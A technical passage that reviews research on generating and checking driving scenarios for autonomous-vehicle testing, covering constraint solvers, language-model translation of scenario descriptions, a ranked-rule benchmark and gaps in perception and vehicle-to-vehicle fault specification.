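The researchers tried seven scenarios. When the solver had a free choice, all 70 runs met their specifications. But runs of the same scenario were very similar, because the solver mostly varied the last step of its previous plan. When the researchers drew the starting distances and other inputs at random, the runs varied much more, but some broke the specification or ran out of time. So if the scenario's author doesn't supply a distribution, the solver's search order determines which scenes engineers test.

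The solver also applies rules that, like Scenic's default requirements, are not written in the scenario. For example, its plans cannot include collisions, and moving vehicles cannot come to a complete stop. A reviewer who reads only the OpenSCENARIO code will miss these rules.

RoadLogic also produced a run that met every condition of the overtaking scenario without being an overtake. The fast car moved into the left lane, and the slow car later moved there too and ended up behind it. No check caught this because the monitor tests only the conditions the author wrote. The author meant the slow car to stay in its lane but did not write that condition.

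The paper's two-line correction has the same kind of flaw, which shows that people make errors of intent too. It requires the slow car to be in lane 0 at the start and at the end, but not in between. The paper numbers lanes from the left, so nothing can be to the left of a car in lane 0. Read literally, the corrected scenario works only if the slow car leaves its lane and comes back, which the correction was supposed to prevent.

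### Solving for a description in plain language

*Traffic Scenario Orchestration from Language via Constraint Satisfaction* (Rong, Zhang et al., 2026) uses GPT-5 to translate a description into constraints and the solver Z3 to search for movements that satisfy them. Suppose the other car is travelling at 10 metres per second and has to start braking 30 metres before the point where the two cars' paths cross and stop 5 metres before it. The car has 25 metres to stop in, so the solver needs a braking rate *a* with 10² / (2*a*) = 25, which gives 2 metres per second squared for 5 seconds.

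The solver runs repeatedly during the simulation because the car under test may not behave as expected. If that car slows down, the other car can wait for it. In four scenarios with hand-written constraints, this replanning raised the success rate by 23%.

Two features of this work would help an auditor. The example description uses named variables for distances, and someone fills in the numbers later, so the model doesn't have to invent them. The researchers also wrote separate code to check whether each run matched its description. That code can catch a mistranslation that a monitor built from GPT-5's own constraints would repeat. But writing such code by hand takes work, and Rong and colleagues did it for only 80 descriptions, each with one other car on the same map. They acknowledge that the model's errors can still spread through the system.

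### Ranked rules and a benchmark

*ScenicRules* turns Scenic programs into a benchmark by adding 19 ranked driving rules. An ordinary program generator wrote its 200 programs for common traffic situations. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote its 27 near-accident programs from California crash reports in about 30 seconds each, and people made mostly minor corrections. The remaining errors mainly involved complicated positions or behaviour.

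Each broken rule adds 2^m to a run's score, where m is the number of rules ranked below it. Suppose avoiding collisions ranks above staying on the road, which ranks above two equally ranked rules, keeping clear on the left and keeping clear on the right. The weights are then 8, 4, 1 and 1, so a collision alone (8) is worse than breaking the other three rules together (6).

The researchers tested this ranking on pairs of trajectories that people had compared. The ranking matched the overall human preference in 80.9% of cases, while individual people typically agreed with that preference about 84% of the time.

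The benchmark then compared two driving policies. The scores below are averages on a scale from 0 (the car broke no rules) to 1 (it broke all of them).

| Programs | Rule-based planner | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Common, vehicles only | 0.127 | 0.134 |
| Common, with pedestrians or cyclists | 0.124 | 0.161 |
| Near-accident, vehicles only | 0.470 | 0.252 |
| Near-accident, with pedestrians or cyclists | 0.265 | 0.105 |

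The rule-based planner did slightly better in common situations and much worse in near-accidents. The overall ranking of the policies therefore depends on how many near-accident programs the benchmark includes, and perhaps on the ranges Gemini wrote into them.

### What a perception specification would add

Most of this work concerns traffic behaviour, not perception. All 19 rules in *ScenicRules* are about how the car moves. A specification for a perception component would also need to cover at least four things:

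- **Lighting.** The template of Safa and colleagues sets every daytime crash at noon and every night-time crash at 10 pm. It would have missed TaxiNet's failures in the early morning and most of its trouble with afternoon shadows.
- **Materials.** The colour of a car, the wetness of the road and the reflectivity of a sign can all affect detection. Adding them to a program helps only if the renderer can draw them realistically.
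- **Sensor faults.** These include dirt on the lens, wrong exposure and missing frames.
- **Unusual objects.** A form that allows only cars and trucks can't describe a fallen ladder or a loose horse, and the simulator would also need a 3D model of each.

Work on communication between vehicles suggests how to specify faults. In *LAST-V2X*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a language model to write tests with lost, late or incorrect messages. Before the simulation starts, a conventional program checks whether the fault can matter. For example, if messages arrive every 0.1 seconds with a delay of 0.05 seconds, and a car stops trusting information older than 0.5 seconds, five messages must be lost to guarantee that the information is too old. Five losses guarantee an age of 0.55 seconds, while four guarantee only 0.45. The researchers then run each test with faulty and with true information,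 and attribute a failure to the fault only if the car fails with the faulty information but not with the true information. Engineers could test missing camera frames in the same way.

If the specification leaves out detection errors and delays, the results can be too optimistic. *VAST* (Ito and Azumi, 2026) found that sharing data from roadside sensors cut collisions from 78% to 40% of simulated runs. But the car received exact object positions from the simulator, without these errors or delays, so real roadside sensors might help less.

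Crash reports may not be the best source for these features, because a police officer who arrives later can't see what the camera saw. A language model might be more useful for reviewing scenario programs. Elmaaroufi and colleagues already have a model list what a crash report leaves out. An engineer could instead give the model a finished scenario program and ask which lighting conditions, materials, faults and objects are missing. The engineer could test both the model and human reviewers by deleting a feature, such as motorcycles, and checking whether they notice.
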